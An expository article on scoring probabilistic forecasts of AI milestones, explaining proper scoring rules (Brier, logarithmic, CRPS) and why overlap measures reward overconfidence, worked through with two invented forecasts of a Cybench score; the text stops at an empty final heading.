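# Scoring probabilistic forecasts of AI milestones: proper scoring rules, overlap measures and error measures

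## What a forecast of an AI milestone says and how it can be checked

People who forecast AI progress predict how capable AI systems will become, how much money those systems will earn, or when a particular milestone will arrive. The more careful forecasters attach probabilities to their predictions. Once the deadline has passed or the milestone has arrived, someone can score the forecast against what happened, and the scores are evidence about whose judgement of AI progress to trust.

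There is more than one way to score a forecast, and different methods sometimes rank different forecasters first. This problem has little to do with AI itself. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, trace it to the fact that the forecast is a probability distribution while the outcome is a single number. They imagine a true distribution from which the outcome came, but add that in practice it "remains hypothetical", so the forecast can only be compared with the observed outcome.

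### Forms of question

Questions about AI milestones come in three forms, and a survey that the website AI Digest opened at the end of 2024 included all three. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the exact wording. One question was whether OpenAI would report, by 31 December 2025, an AI system that scored Medium or higher for cybersecurity risk on the company's own scale from Low to Critical. This is a yes/no question about whether an event will happen by a date, so a single probability is a complete answer. The respondents' median answer was 60%, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, and the event did happen, when OpenAI's Deep Research system reached the Medium level.

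Another question was about the value of a measure on a date, in this case the best score on Cybench by 31 December 2025. Cybench is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for AI systems. Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled it from 40 professional-level tasks in four "capture the flag" competitions, where contestants look for weaknesses in computer programs and exploit them. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest task and about 25 hours for the hardest. A system's score is the percentage of tasks it solves, so the answer can be anything from 0 to 100, and one probability is not enough to describe what a forecaster believes.

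The remaining form of forecast is about when an event will happen. The survey asked about "High Level Machine Intelligence", meaning AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents named the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance that it would exist. The forecasting platform Metaculus also posted the question. An early copy of its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows the answer as a calendar date, 25 January 2033, based on only four forecasters.

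A question about a quantity or a date can be turned into a yes/no question by picking a threshold or a cutoff date. For example, the Cybench question can become whether the best score at the end of 2025 will be above 75%, and the question about machine intelligence can become whether it will exist by the end of 2030. A forecaster who gives probabilities for all possible values of a quantity or a date has therefore answered every such yes/no question. This is called a *distributional forecast*. A single best guess is called a *point forecast*, and it leaves all but a few of the yes/no questions unanswered.

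The first two forms can be checked on a known date, but a question about the date of an event stays open until the event happens. That could take decades, and the event may never happen.

### Two forecasts of the same score

Suppose two invented forecasters, A and B, had answered the Cybench question with full distributions at the time of the survey. The best score at that point was 35%, according to the organisers' materials. Both forecasters gave normal distributions (bell curves). A's had a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and B's had a mean of 56% and a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

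A's mean is 62%, the same as the survey's median forecast, but A does not represent the crowd. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the survey's aggregate is the median of the individual forecasters' medians. That aggregate has no spread, so A's standard deviation is made up.

A's forecast can be drawn as a bell-shaped curve above a horizontal axis of possible scores from 0 to 100, with its peak at 62. The curve is the *density*. Probabilities are areas under the curve, not heights, so the area between 60 and 70 is the probability that A gave to a score in that range. At the peak the height is about 0.04 per percentage point, so a slice one point wide around 62 holds about 4% of the probability. A slice of the same width around 72 holds about 2.4%. The height also depends on the unit, so if the axis ran from 0 to 1, the height at the peak would be about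 4, even though the forecast would be the same.

The *cumulative distribution function*, or CDF, is a second curve over the same axis that gives the probability that the outcome will be a given score or less. Its height at each score is the area under the bell to the left of that score, so it rises from 0 on the left to 1 on the right in a stretched S shape. For A it passes through 0.5 at a score of 62 and about 0.84 at 72. We can also use it to answer the earlier yes/no questions. At 75 the CDF is 0.903, so A's probability for a score above 75% was 9.7%.

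A *quantile* is the score at which the same curve reaches a given height. The 50% quantile is the *median*, the score that A thought the result was as likely to exceed as not. For a normal distribution, the median equals the mean. The 10% quantile of A's forecast is 49.2 and the 90% quantile is 74.8. The range between them is A's central *80% interval*, which leaves a 10% probability on each side.

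B's bell curve is lower and more than twice as wide. It peaks at 56, at a height of about 0.018, and B's S-shaped curve rises more gently.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, and also median | 62 | 56 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 22 |
| 10% quantile | 49.2 | 27.8 |
| 90% quantile | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Width of the 80% interval | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Probability of a score above 75 | 9.7% | 19.4% |

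A normal distribution extends without limit in both directions, but a Cybench score must lie between 0 and 100. A's curve puts less than 0.01% of its probability outside that range, and B's puts about 2.8% there. The calculations with A and B ignore these small amounts.

A forecast of a date can also be drawn as a CDF, with calendar time along the horizontal axis. The height of the curve at the end of 2030 is the probability that the event will have happened by then. In the survey question about machine intelligence, respondents were asked for one point on this curve, the median. The only difference from the earlier case is that the curve need not reach 1, because a forecaster may assign some probability to the event never happening.

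Few people write down a whole probability curve. In the AI Digest survey, respondents gave a best guess and could add an 80% interval. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes a list of quantiles and a large sample of simulated outcomes as the usual substitutes for an exact formula. Samples are flexible, but a very large number is needed to represent the far ends of a distribution well, so large forecasting projects often collect quantiles instead.

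### Calibration and sharpness

A single event can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0 or exactly 1. The forecast for OpenAI's cybersecurity rating was 60%, and the event happened. That outcome would have been possible even if the right probability had been 30%, and unsurprising if it had been 90%. If the event had not happened, 60% could still have been right, since events with that probability fail to happen four times in ten.

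*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) retells a 1986 example from the statistician Philip Dawid, in which forecasters state the chance of rain on the next day as 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Nothing can be said about the accuracy of the forecast for any single day. But one can collect all the days on which the forecaster said 0.3 and count how many were wet, then do the same for every other number on the scale. For a Chicago forecaster's 2,820 forecasts from 1972 to 1976, the counts agreed well with the stated probabilities. The verdict that "this forecaster was doing a good job" applies only to the forecasts taken together.

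This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is *calibration*. It does not require the events to be similar. *On Individual Risk* (2014) starts from a separate probability for each case, based on whatever is known about that case, and treats these as forecasts of different events. Someone forecasting AI milestones could likewise pool a question about a benchmark with one about revenue. However, they would have few outcomes to check. The AI Digest survey had about a dozen questions for a whole year, whereas a weather forecaster gets a new outcome every day.

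*Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) defines a distributional forecast as calibrated if the outcome cannot be told apart from a random draw from the forecast distribution. Over many questions, about 80% of the outcomes should therefore fall inside the 80% intervals and about half should fall below the medians, and the same applies to every other quantile. Bosse and colleagues call forecasts *overconfident* if they are too narrow, so that too many outcomes fall outside their intervals, and *underconfident* if they are too wide.

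Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster, as a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows. In each of 10,000 rounds, a number μ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The "ideal" forecaster knows μ and forecasts the distribution the outcome is drawn from. The "climatological" forecaster knows nothing about the current round and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Gneiting and colleagues recorded the value of the forecast CDF at the outcome in each round. If a forecaster is calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They did so for both forecasters, so this test could not tell them apart.

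Gneiting and colleagues also included a case from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a forecaster picks at random among three distributions in each round. One is too high, one is too low, and one has the right centre but is too wide. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors offset one another, so the heights again look evenly spread.

The ideal forecaster differs from the climatological one in *sharpness*, the concentration of the forecast distribution. The ideal forecaster's 80% interval is about 2.6 units wide, and the climatological forecaster's is about 3.6. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so one can measure it before the outcome is known. But sharpness alone does not make a forecast good, since anybody can draw a narrow curve. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose that a forecaster should make the distribution as sharp as possible *subject to calibration*. This goal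 seems sound, but it does not settle how to rank a sharp forecaster who is slightly miscalibrated against a vague one who is calibrated. With only a handful of outcomes, it may also be impossible to tell who is calibrated.

A single outcome cannot show that a probability was correct, but it is still evidence. If one person gave an event a 60% chance, another gave it 20%, and the event happened, that counts somewhat in favour of the first person's forecast. Measures of forecast quality are meant to quantify how much.

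### The outcome, and ways to judge it

Epoch AI records that the Cybench question resolved at 82%. Anthropic reported the same figure in the document it published with its model Claude Opus 4.5. The figure is the model's average success rate at the first attempt on 39 of the benchmark's 40 tasks.

Four families of measure could now apply to A and B. *Proper scores* turn the whole distribution and the outcome into one number, using a rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The most common ones for quantities are the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the logarithmic score. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) describes proper scores as assessing calibration and sharpness together. *Overlap* is the amount of probability that two distributions share, such as a forecast and the observed distribution of a set of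 outcomes. *Point error* is the distance between the outcome and one number taken from the forecast, usually its median or mean. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes, over a series of questions, that fall inside the stated intervals.

Each forecast was better in some respects, given the actual score of 82%. A's median was closer, at 20 points too low compared with B's 26, and A's forecast was much sharper. But the outcome fell inside B's 80% interval, which reached 84.2, and outside A's, which ended at 74.8. B had also given a score of 82 or more a probability of 11.9%, compared with A's 2.3%.

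## The mathematical case for CRPS and the logarithmic score

A *scoring rule* S(F, y) takes a forecast distribution F, such as A's or B's, and an outcome y, and combines the forecast's strengths and weaknesses into a single number. Lower scores are better here, but the literature uses both conventions. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so its formulas have the opposite sign. Most of the more recent work treats scores as penalties, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

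The case for the CRPS and the logarithmic score is that both are *strictly proper*, and that for each, a simple formula gives how much misreporting worsens a forecaster's expected score.

### Propriety

Suppose that a forecaster believes the outcome will come from a distribution G but reports a distribution F. The forecaster does not know the outcome yet, but can work out an expected score by averaging S(F, y) over all possible outcomes y, with the probabilities in G as weights. Write S(F, G) for this average. A scoring rule is *proper* if

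S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G)

for every F and every G. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when F and G are the same. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who reports anything other than G expects a worse score.

G can also be the true distribution of the outcomes. The inequality then means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Computing a score requires only F and y, not knowledge of the true distribution.

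Many plausible rules fail this test. Gneiting and Raftery discuss one that statisticians have used to choose between models, which adds the squared error of the forecast's mean to the forecast's variance. This penalises both inaccuracy and vagueness, but forecasters do best under it by hiding all their uncertainty. Forecaster A, for example, has a standard deviation of 10 and so an expected squared error of 100. If A reports honestly, the variance adds another 100, for an expected score of 200. If A claims to be certain of 62, the variance is 0 and the expected score is only 100.

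A proper rule stays proper if we multiply it by a positive constant or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, because neither change affects which report is best. Dividing it by another score can make it improper. Meteorologists often use a *skill score*, which rescales a forecaster's average score so that a perfect forecast gets 1 and a reference forecast gets 0. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying rule is proper. For one common skill score, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the advantage of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but a survey with a dozen questions may be too small for this to happen.

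Propriety also concerns only the expected score, so a forecaster who just wants to win a tournament may still have a reason to report a forecast that differs from their beliefs.

### From rain forecasts to a general theory

The idea comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that forecasters were tempted either to ignore the system that graded them or to choose their forecasts to suit it, by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) proposed a score to remove this temptation. For each category, such as rain or no rain, the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) is squared. The squares are summed over the categories, and the sums are averaged over all forecasts. The score ranges from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible.

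Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who could not tell the occasions apart could have scored no better than 0.42, by stating 30% every time. Stating 20% every time would have scored 0.44. Brier added that a forecaster could not game the score by stating only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

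For yes/no questions, most authors now count only one of the two categories, which halves the number. The *Brier score* is then (r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Its propriety takes one line of algebra. If the forecaster's real belief is p, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other term, (r − p)², is the expected loss from misreporting, and it is 0 only if r = p. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.6, for example, reporting 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, reporting 0.8 gives 0.28, and reporting 1 gives 0.40.

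In 1952 I. J. Good proposed the logarithm of the stated probability as a score. In 1956 John McCarthy asked what all such scoring rules have in common. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that he had imagined paying a weatherman based on his stated probabilities and the weather that followed. Waghmare and Ziegel credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety in its present sense, and with a description of every proper rule for a finite list of outcomes. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to generalise that description to include densities. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) extended it to outcomes of any kind.

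The result is easiest to see for a yes/no question. If a forecaster believes the event has probability p and reports it honestly, their expected Brier score is p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this is a curve that rises from 0 at both ends to 0.25 in the middle. A forecaster who reports 0.6 whatever their belief scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, so their expected score is a straight line from 0.36 at p = 0 to 0.16 at p = 1. The line touches the curve at p = 0.6, where the report is honest, and lies above it everywhere else. The gap between them is the expected loss from misreporting.

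A rule is proper if the line for every possible report touches the curve at the honest point and never passes below it. This is possible only if the curve is a dome without dips. If the dome also has no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper. Conversely, we can make a proper rule from any smooth dome by taking the tangent at each r and using its heights at p = 1 and p = 0 as the scores for "yes" and "no". When scores are rewards, the dome becomes a bowl, which is why the theorem usually refers to convex functions.

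There are therefore as many proper rules as there are domes, so propriety excludes bad rules but leaves many to choose from. Gneiting and Raftery also present a theorem by Mark Schervish that helps to compare them. Someone might take a precaution only if the probability of an event exceeds a threshold q, which depends on the losses from the two possible mistakes. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule for yes/no questions adds up the losses from such decisions over all thresholds, and the rules differ in the weight they give each q. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives q the weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%, so small differences in probability matter far more near certainty.

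### The logarithmic score

The *logarithmic score* is −ln f(y), where f(y) is the forecast probability of the outcome y. The score is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, 2.30 if it was 10%, and 4.61 if it was 1%. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, f(y) is the height of the density curve at the outcome. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores to evaluate its forecasters, according to Waghmare and Ziegel.

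To prove that the rule is proper, take a finite list of outcomes with true probabilities g and reported probabilities f. The expected score of the report is the sum of g ln(1/f) over all outcomes, and the expected score of an honest report is the sum of g ln(1/g). The difference is

S(F, G) − S(G, G) = Σ g ln(g/f).

This quantity is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the report from the truth. It cannot be negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1. If we put f/g in place of x and multiply by g, we get g ln(f/g) ≤ f − g for each outcome. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand sides add up to at most 0. The divergence is the negative of the sum of the left-hand sides, so it is at least 0. Since ln x equals x − 1 only at x = 1, the divergence is 0 only if f = g everywhere. The same argument works for densities, with integrals in place of sums.

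If an event has a true probability of 60% and someone reports 80%, for example, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.105. The expected score is 0.673 for a report of 60% and 0.778 for a report of 80%.

The order of the two distributions matters, and readers can easily pick up the wrong one. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) prints the divergence in formula (10) as Σ f ln(f/g), where F is the forecast and G is the distribution of the observations. The paper's own general definition, S(F, G) − S(G, G), gives the reverse for the logarithmic score, Σ g ln(g/f). In the example above, the printed formula gives 0.092 instead of 0.105. When there is only a single observed outcome y, all other outcomes have an observed frequency of 0, so the printed formula is infinite for every forecast that was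 not certain of y. The correct order gives −ln f(y), which is the logarithmic score itself.

The logarithmic score is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the density the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusions should be judged in this way, and showed that, under some regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is the only proper local rule (apart from changes of scale and added terms that depend only on the outcome). Gneiting and Raftery call his view of how to judge conclusions open to debate. Suppose that two people each gave a 20% probability to a Cybench score between 80% and 90%. One put the remaining 80% between 70% and 80%, and the other put it between 0% and 10%. If the result falls between 80% and 90%, and we score the probabilities of these ranges, both get a logarithmic score of 1.61, even though the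 first person put the remaining probability much closer to the result.

The logarithmic score grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches 0, and it is infinite at 0. A forecaster who spread all their probability between 40% and 80% on the Cybench question would have received an infinite score, because the actual result was 82%. Their average would then stay infinite however well they did on later questions. They could have avoided this by leaving a little probability outside the range, though the penalty may seem harsh for a miss of two percentage points.

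The logarithmic score depends on the unit of measurement because the height of a density does. If we measured Cybench results from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 100, every logarithmic score would fall by 4.61. Differences between forecasters on the same question would stay the same, so their ranking would not change. But a single score means little on its own, and it can be negative.

A more awkward problem arises when people forecast a density but the outcome can take only certain values. If a benchmark result is reported in whole percentage points, a forecaster could draw an extremely thin, tall spike at each whole number and make the density at the outcome as high as they liked. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a prediction contest at a 2005 workshop in Southampton. Scoring the probability of each whole number, or using a rule based on the CDF, removes the problem.

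### The continuous ranked probability score

Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, found the logarithmic score and similar rules "somewhat deficient" because they depend on the density at the exact outcome but not on the probability nearby. To take the whole distribution into account, they built a rule from yes/no questions.

Matheson and Winkler's construction, published in the journal article *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976), starts with a threshold x that the forecaster does not know. A proper rule for yes/no questions can score F(x), the value of the forecast's CDF at that threshold. Since the threshold could be anywhere, the forecaster should report an honest probability for every x. But the score would depend heavily on which threshold the experimenter chose, so Matheson and Winkler added up the scores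 for all thresholds.

With the Brier score as the yes/no rule, the result is the *continuous ranked probability score*:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The expression 1{y ≤ x} is 0 when the threshold x is below the outcome y and 1 otherwise, so its graph is a step at y. The CRPS squares the gap between the forecast's S-shaped curve and this step, then adds up the squared gaps along the axis.

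At a threshold of 75%, for instance, A's CDF is 0.903. The outcome was higher than 75%, so A's Brier score is 0.903², or 0.816. B's CDF is 0.806, which gives 0.650. At a threshold of 50%, A's Brier score is 0.013 and B's is 0.154, because B gave a much higher probability to a result below 50%. The two CDFs cross at 67%. Adding up the Brier scores over all thresholds in each part of the axis gives the following contributions, in percentage points.

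| Thresholds | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 67% | 2.97 | 6.53 |
| From 67% to 82% | 11.56 | 9.53 |
| Above 82% | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| CRPS (before rounding of the parts) | 14.53 | 16.15 |

The CRPS can also be written without CDFs. Let X and X′ be two independent random draws from the forecast distribution, and let E stand for the average over many such draws. If the distribution has a finite mean, then

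CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

This is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. It equals the integral because the average distance between two numbers is the probability that a threshold x lies between them, integrated over all x. A threshold below the outcome lies between X and y with probability F(x), and between X and X′ with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). Subtracting half the second probability from the first leaves F(x)², the Brier score at that threshold. For a threshold above the outcome, the same subtraction leaves (1 − F(x))².

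For A, the average distance to the outcome is 20.17 percentage points and half the average distance between two draws is 5.64, so the CRPS is again 14.53. For B the numbers are 28.56 and 12.41.

If someone gives a point forecast, all draws are the same number, so the distance between them is 0 and the CRPS is the absolute error. If A had stated only the median of 62%, the score would have been 20. Gneiting and Raftery consider this a practical advantage, since it lets us directly compare people who give distributions with people who give a best guess. The score is also in the unit of the outcome, which makes it easy to read. But when we combine scores from questions with different units, a question about revenue in millions of dollars would far outweigh a question about a percentage.

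The proof that the CRPS is proper follows from the one for the Brier score. At each threshold x, someone who reports F(x) when the true probability is G(x) has an expected loss of (F(x) − G(x))². Adding up over all thresholds gives

S(F, G) − S(G, G) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

The integral is 0 only if the two curves coincide. An honest forecaster still has an expected score of ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx, which is larger for more dispersed distributions. Matheson and Winkler therefore split the expected score into a part that rewards honesty and a part that rewards expertise, or sharpness. Calculated under each forecaster's own beliefs, the expected CRPS is 5.64 for A and 12.41 for B.

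We can use A's and B's distributions to compare how the two rules penalize misreporting. If A's distribution were true and somebody reported B's, the expected loss would be 1.82 percentage points of CRPS. It would be the same if B's were true and somebody reported A's, because squaring removes the sign of the difference. Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss depends on which distribution is true. It is 0.43 for reporting B's wide distribution when A's narrow one is true, and 1.31 for the reverse.

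The two rules also differ in which outcome gives a forecaster the best (lowest) score. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, show this with a lopsided distribution for a quantity that cannot be negative. In their example, the logarithmic score is lowest if the outcome falls at the peak of the density, 1.5, while the CRPS is lowest if it falls at the median, about 2.5. This difference matters for AI milestones because forecasts of dates are often lopsided in the same direction, with a peak in the near future and a long tail of later years.

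The two scores also differ when the forecast is a set of simulated outcomes. Jordan and colleagues note that one can compute the CRPS directly from the sample, by averaging the distances in the formula with X and X′. For the logarithmic score, one must first estimate a density from the sample, and if the outcome falls in the tail, the score may depend heavily on how much one smooths the data.

The CRPS is strictly proper only among distributions with a finite mean. A forecast that gives some probability to a milestone never happening has no finite mean. Its CDF levels off below 1, so if the milestone does happen, the squared gap between the CDF and 1 persists for all later dates and the integral is infinite. Matheson and Winkler allowed the experimenter to give some thresholds more weight than others, which provides a remedy. Giving no weight to dates after a fixed horizon keeps the score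 finite and proper, although forecasters then have no incentive to be honest about later dates.

### The scores of A and B

For a normal distribution there is no need to compute the integral. Let z be the number of standard deviations σ by which the outcome exceeds the mean. Write φ(z) for the height of the standard normal density at z and Φ(z) for its CDF. Then

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

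and

logarithmic score = ½ ln(2π) + ln σ + ½z².

With the outcome of 82%, the steps are as follows.

| Step | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 10 | 22 |
| z | (82 − 62)/10 = 2.000 | (82 − 56)/22 = 1.182 |
| Φ(z) | 0.9772 | 0.8814 |
| φ(z) | 0.0540 | 0.1984 |
| z(2Φ(z) − 1) | 1.9090 | 0.9014 |
| 2φ(z) | 0.1080 | 0.3969 |
| 1/√π | 0.5642 | 0.5642 |
| Sum in the brackets | 1.4528 | 0.7341 |
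| **CRPS** | **14.53** | **16.15** |
| ½ ln(2π) | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| ln σ | 2.303 | 3.091 |
| ½z² | 2.000 | 0.698 |
| **Logarithmic score** | **5.22** | **4.71** |

A has the better CRPS, by 1.62 percentage points. B has the better logarithmic score, by 0.51, which means that B's density at 82% was about 1.67 times A's. The two rules can rank the forecasts differently even though both are strictly proper. Propriety means that A and B each had the best expected score, under either rule, by reporting what they believed. It does not determine which of them scores better on a particular outcome.

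## The mathematical case against ranking forecasts by overlap

Overlap measures how much probability two distributions have in common, on a scale from 0 to 1. If A and B are ranked by how much each forecast overlaps with what happened, and the question has only one outcome, forecasters get their best expected overlap by claiming to be certain. Overlap does look simpler than the CRPS and the logarithmic score, which mean little to a reader who has not seen the formulas.

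### What overlap measures

To calculate the overlap of two distributions F and G, divide the possible values into bins and write f and g for the probabilities that F and G give to a bin. Keep the smaller of the two in each bin, then add up the results:

overlap(F, G) = Σ min(f, g).

For example, if F gives three bins the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and G gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the overlap is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. Identical distributions have an overlap of 1, and distributions with no bin in common have an overlap of 0. A higher overlap is better, unlike with the CRPS and the logarithmic score.

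Statisticians more often use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences |f − g|. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference. If we add this up over all bins, the half-sums come to 1, so

overlap = 1 − total variation distance.

The distance in the example is 0.2, which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that F and G give to any one event. The first bin has this difference, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3.

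We can measure the overlap of two density curves without bins, as the area that lies under both curves. This area is 0.62 for A and B, so their total variation distance is 0.38. Their probabilities therefore differed by at most 38 percentage points on any yes/no question about the Cybench score. They differed by that much on whether the score would be between 49% and 78%, which A thought 85% likely and B 47% likely.

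Climate scientists know overlap as the *Perkins skill score*. Sarah Perkins and three colleagues used it in 2007 to compare simulated and observed daily temperature and rainfall over Australia. A climate model cannot predict the weather on a particular day decades ahead, but the distribution of its simulated days should resemble that of the observed ones. Two distributions can have the same average but very different extremes, and overlap reflects the difference. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues describe the Perkins study as a pioneering effort to compare whole distributions instead of summary statistics. Climate-analysis software such as RCAT still includes the score.

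A study of daily weather has thousands of observations to fill its bins. A question about an AI milestone has one.

### A single outcome

With a single outcome, the observed distribution has probability 1 in the bin that contains the outcome and 0 in every other bin. The smaller of the forecast and observed probabilities is therefore f in the outcome's bin and 0 elsewhere, so the overlap equals the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome's bin. This is the *linear score*, which is the logarithmic score without the logarithm, and higher values are better.

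The linear score is not proper. Suppose three bins have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the forecaster knows this. The expected linear score of a report is the sum of g × f over the bins. An honest report has an expected score of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, but a report that gives the first bin a probability of 1 has an expected score of 0.50. The table compares these scores with the expected logarithmic score and the expected Brier score, which is summed over the bins and is better when lower.

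| Reported probabilities | Overlap (higher is better) | Logarithmic score | Summed Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | 0.38 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 0.68 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | infinite | 1.00 |

Both proper scores are best when the report is honest and get worse as it becomes more or less extreme, whereas overlap keeps improving as the report becomes more extreme. If the forecaster moves one percentage point of probability from the third bin to the first, the expected overlap rises by 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 0.003. Moving the next point adds just as much, so the forecaster has no reason to stop until the first bin holds all the probability.

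Overlap can reward overconfidence even when nobody is gaming the score. Over a hundred questions like this one, a calibrated forecaster has an expected average overlap of 0.38. An overconfident forecaster who sincerely believes that the most likely bin is certain has an expected average of 0.50, even though half of those forecasts turn out to be wrong. The same problem affects any ranking of forecasters by the average probability they gave to the outcome, a measure used in some published scores of AI forecasts.

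For a single question, overlap ranks forecasters in the same order as the logarithmic score of the same bins, because the logarithm rises whenever the probability does. The rankings can differ when we average over questions. Suppose one forecaster gave 90% and 10% to the bins that contained the outcomes of two questions, and another gave 45% both times. The first has the higher average overlap, 0.50 to 0.45, but the second has the better average logarithmic score, 0.80 to 1.20 (lower is better), because that score penalises the 10% heavily.

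Brehmer and Gneiting (2019), in *Properization*, show that the best report for a yes/no event under the linear score is 100% if the forecaster thinks the event is at least 50% likely and 0% otherwise. They also describe a general way to make an improper rule proper, which is to replace each report before scoring with the one that would be best under the rule if the original report were the forecaster's true belief. For the linear score, this means rounding every probability to 0% or 100%. The resulting score is the *misclassification rate*, the share of events for which the forecaster was on the wrong side of 50%. It is proper but not strictly proper, and it scores a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast the same.

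For densities, not even this repair works, as Brehmer and Gneiting show, because there is no best report. To see why, suppose that a forecaster's belief is a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the report has the same mean but a standard deviation of r. The expected density at the outcome is then

1/√(2π(s² + r²)).

This follows because the expected density at the outcome equals the density at zero of the difference between independent draws from the report and the belief. The variance of the difference between two independent normal variables is the sum of their variances.

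The forecaster cannot change s but can make r as small as they like, and the expression rises as r shrinks. A's honest report, with a standard deviation of 10, has an expected density of 0.0282 at the outcome. If A reports a standard deviation of 5, this rises to 0.0357, and a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.0397. The limit is 0.0399, about 41% above the honest value. No report with a density reaches the limit, because that would require zero width, so a slightly narrower report always scores slightly higher.

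In 1999, Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger proposed a *probability score* for weather forecasts that instead gives credit for all the probability within some distance of the outcome. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that it is only a smoothed linear score, and again no density is the best report. If the score is the probability within five percentage points of the outcome, A expects 27.6% from an honest report but can expect nearly 38.3% by putting almost all the probability very close to 62%.

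### Several outcomes

If overlap works badly because there is only one outcome, pooling a few questions might fix it. Suppose there are five independent AI milestones, each with a 10% chance of happening this year. A forecaster states one rate for the whole group, and we measure the overlap between that rate and the share of the milestones that happened. There are only two bins, "happened" and "did not happen", so the overlap is 1 minus the absolute difference between the stated rate and the share.

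| Milestones that happen | Probability | Observed rate | Overlap if the forecast is 0% | Overlap if the forecast is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 32.8% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 or more | 0.9% | 60% or more | 0.4 or less | 0.5 or less |
| **Expected overlap** | | | **0.900** | **0.882** |

The true rate is 10%, but a forecaster who reports that the milestones are impossible has a better expected overlap than one who reports 10%. The report with the best expected overlap is the one with the smallest expected absolute distance from the observed rate, which is always the median of the observed rate. Here the median is 0, because there is a 59% chance that none of the milestones happens. Raising the report slightly above 0 moves it further from the observed rate with a probability of 59% and closer to it with a probability of 41%.

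Squaring the difference solves the problem. The expected squared difference between a report and a random quantity is smallest when the report equals the quantity's mean, and the mean of the observed rate is the true rate. The expected squared difference is 0.018 for a report of 10% and 0.028 for a report of 0%.

Adding milestones can reverse the direction of the distortion before making it small. With seven milestones, the median number that happen is one, so the best report is 1/7, or 14.3%. With ten, the best report happens to be the honest 10%, and with fifteen it is 6.7%. But the median number of events is always less than one away from the expected number, so with n milestones the best report is less than 1/n away from the true probability. With a thousand milestones, the distortion would be smaller than a tenth of a percentage point, but nobody has a thousand resolved AI milestones,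 let alone independent ones with the same probability.

### Propriety for distances between distributions

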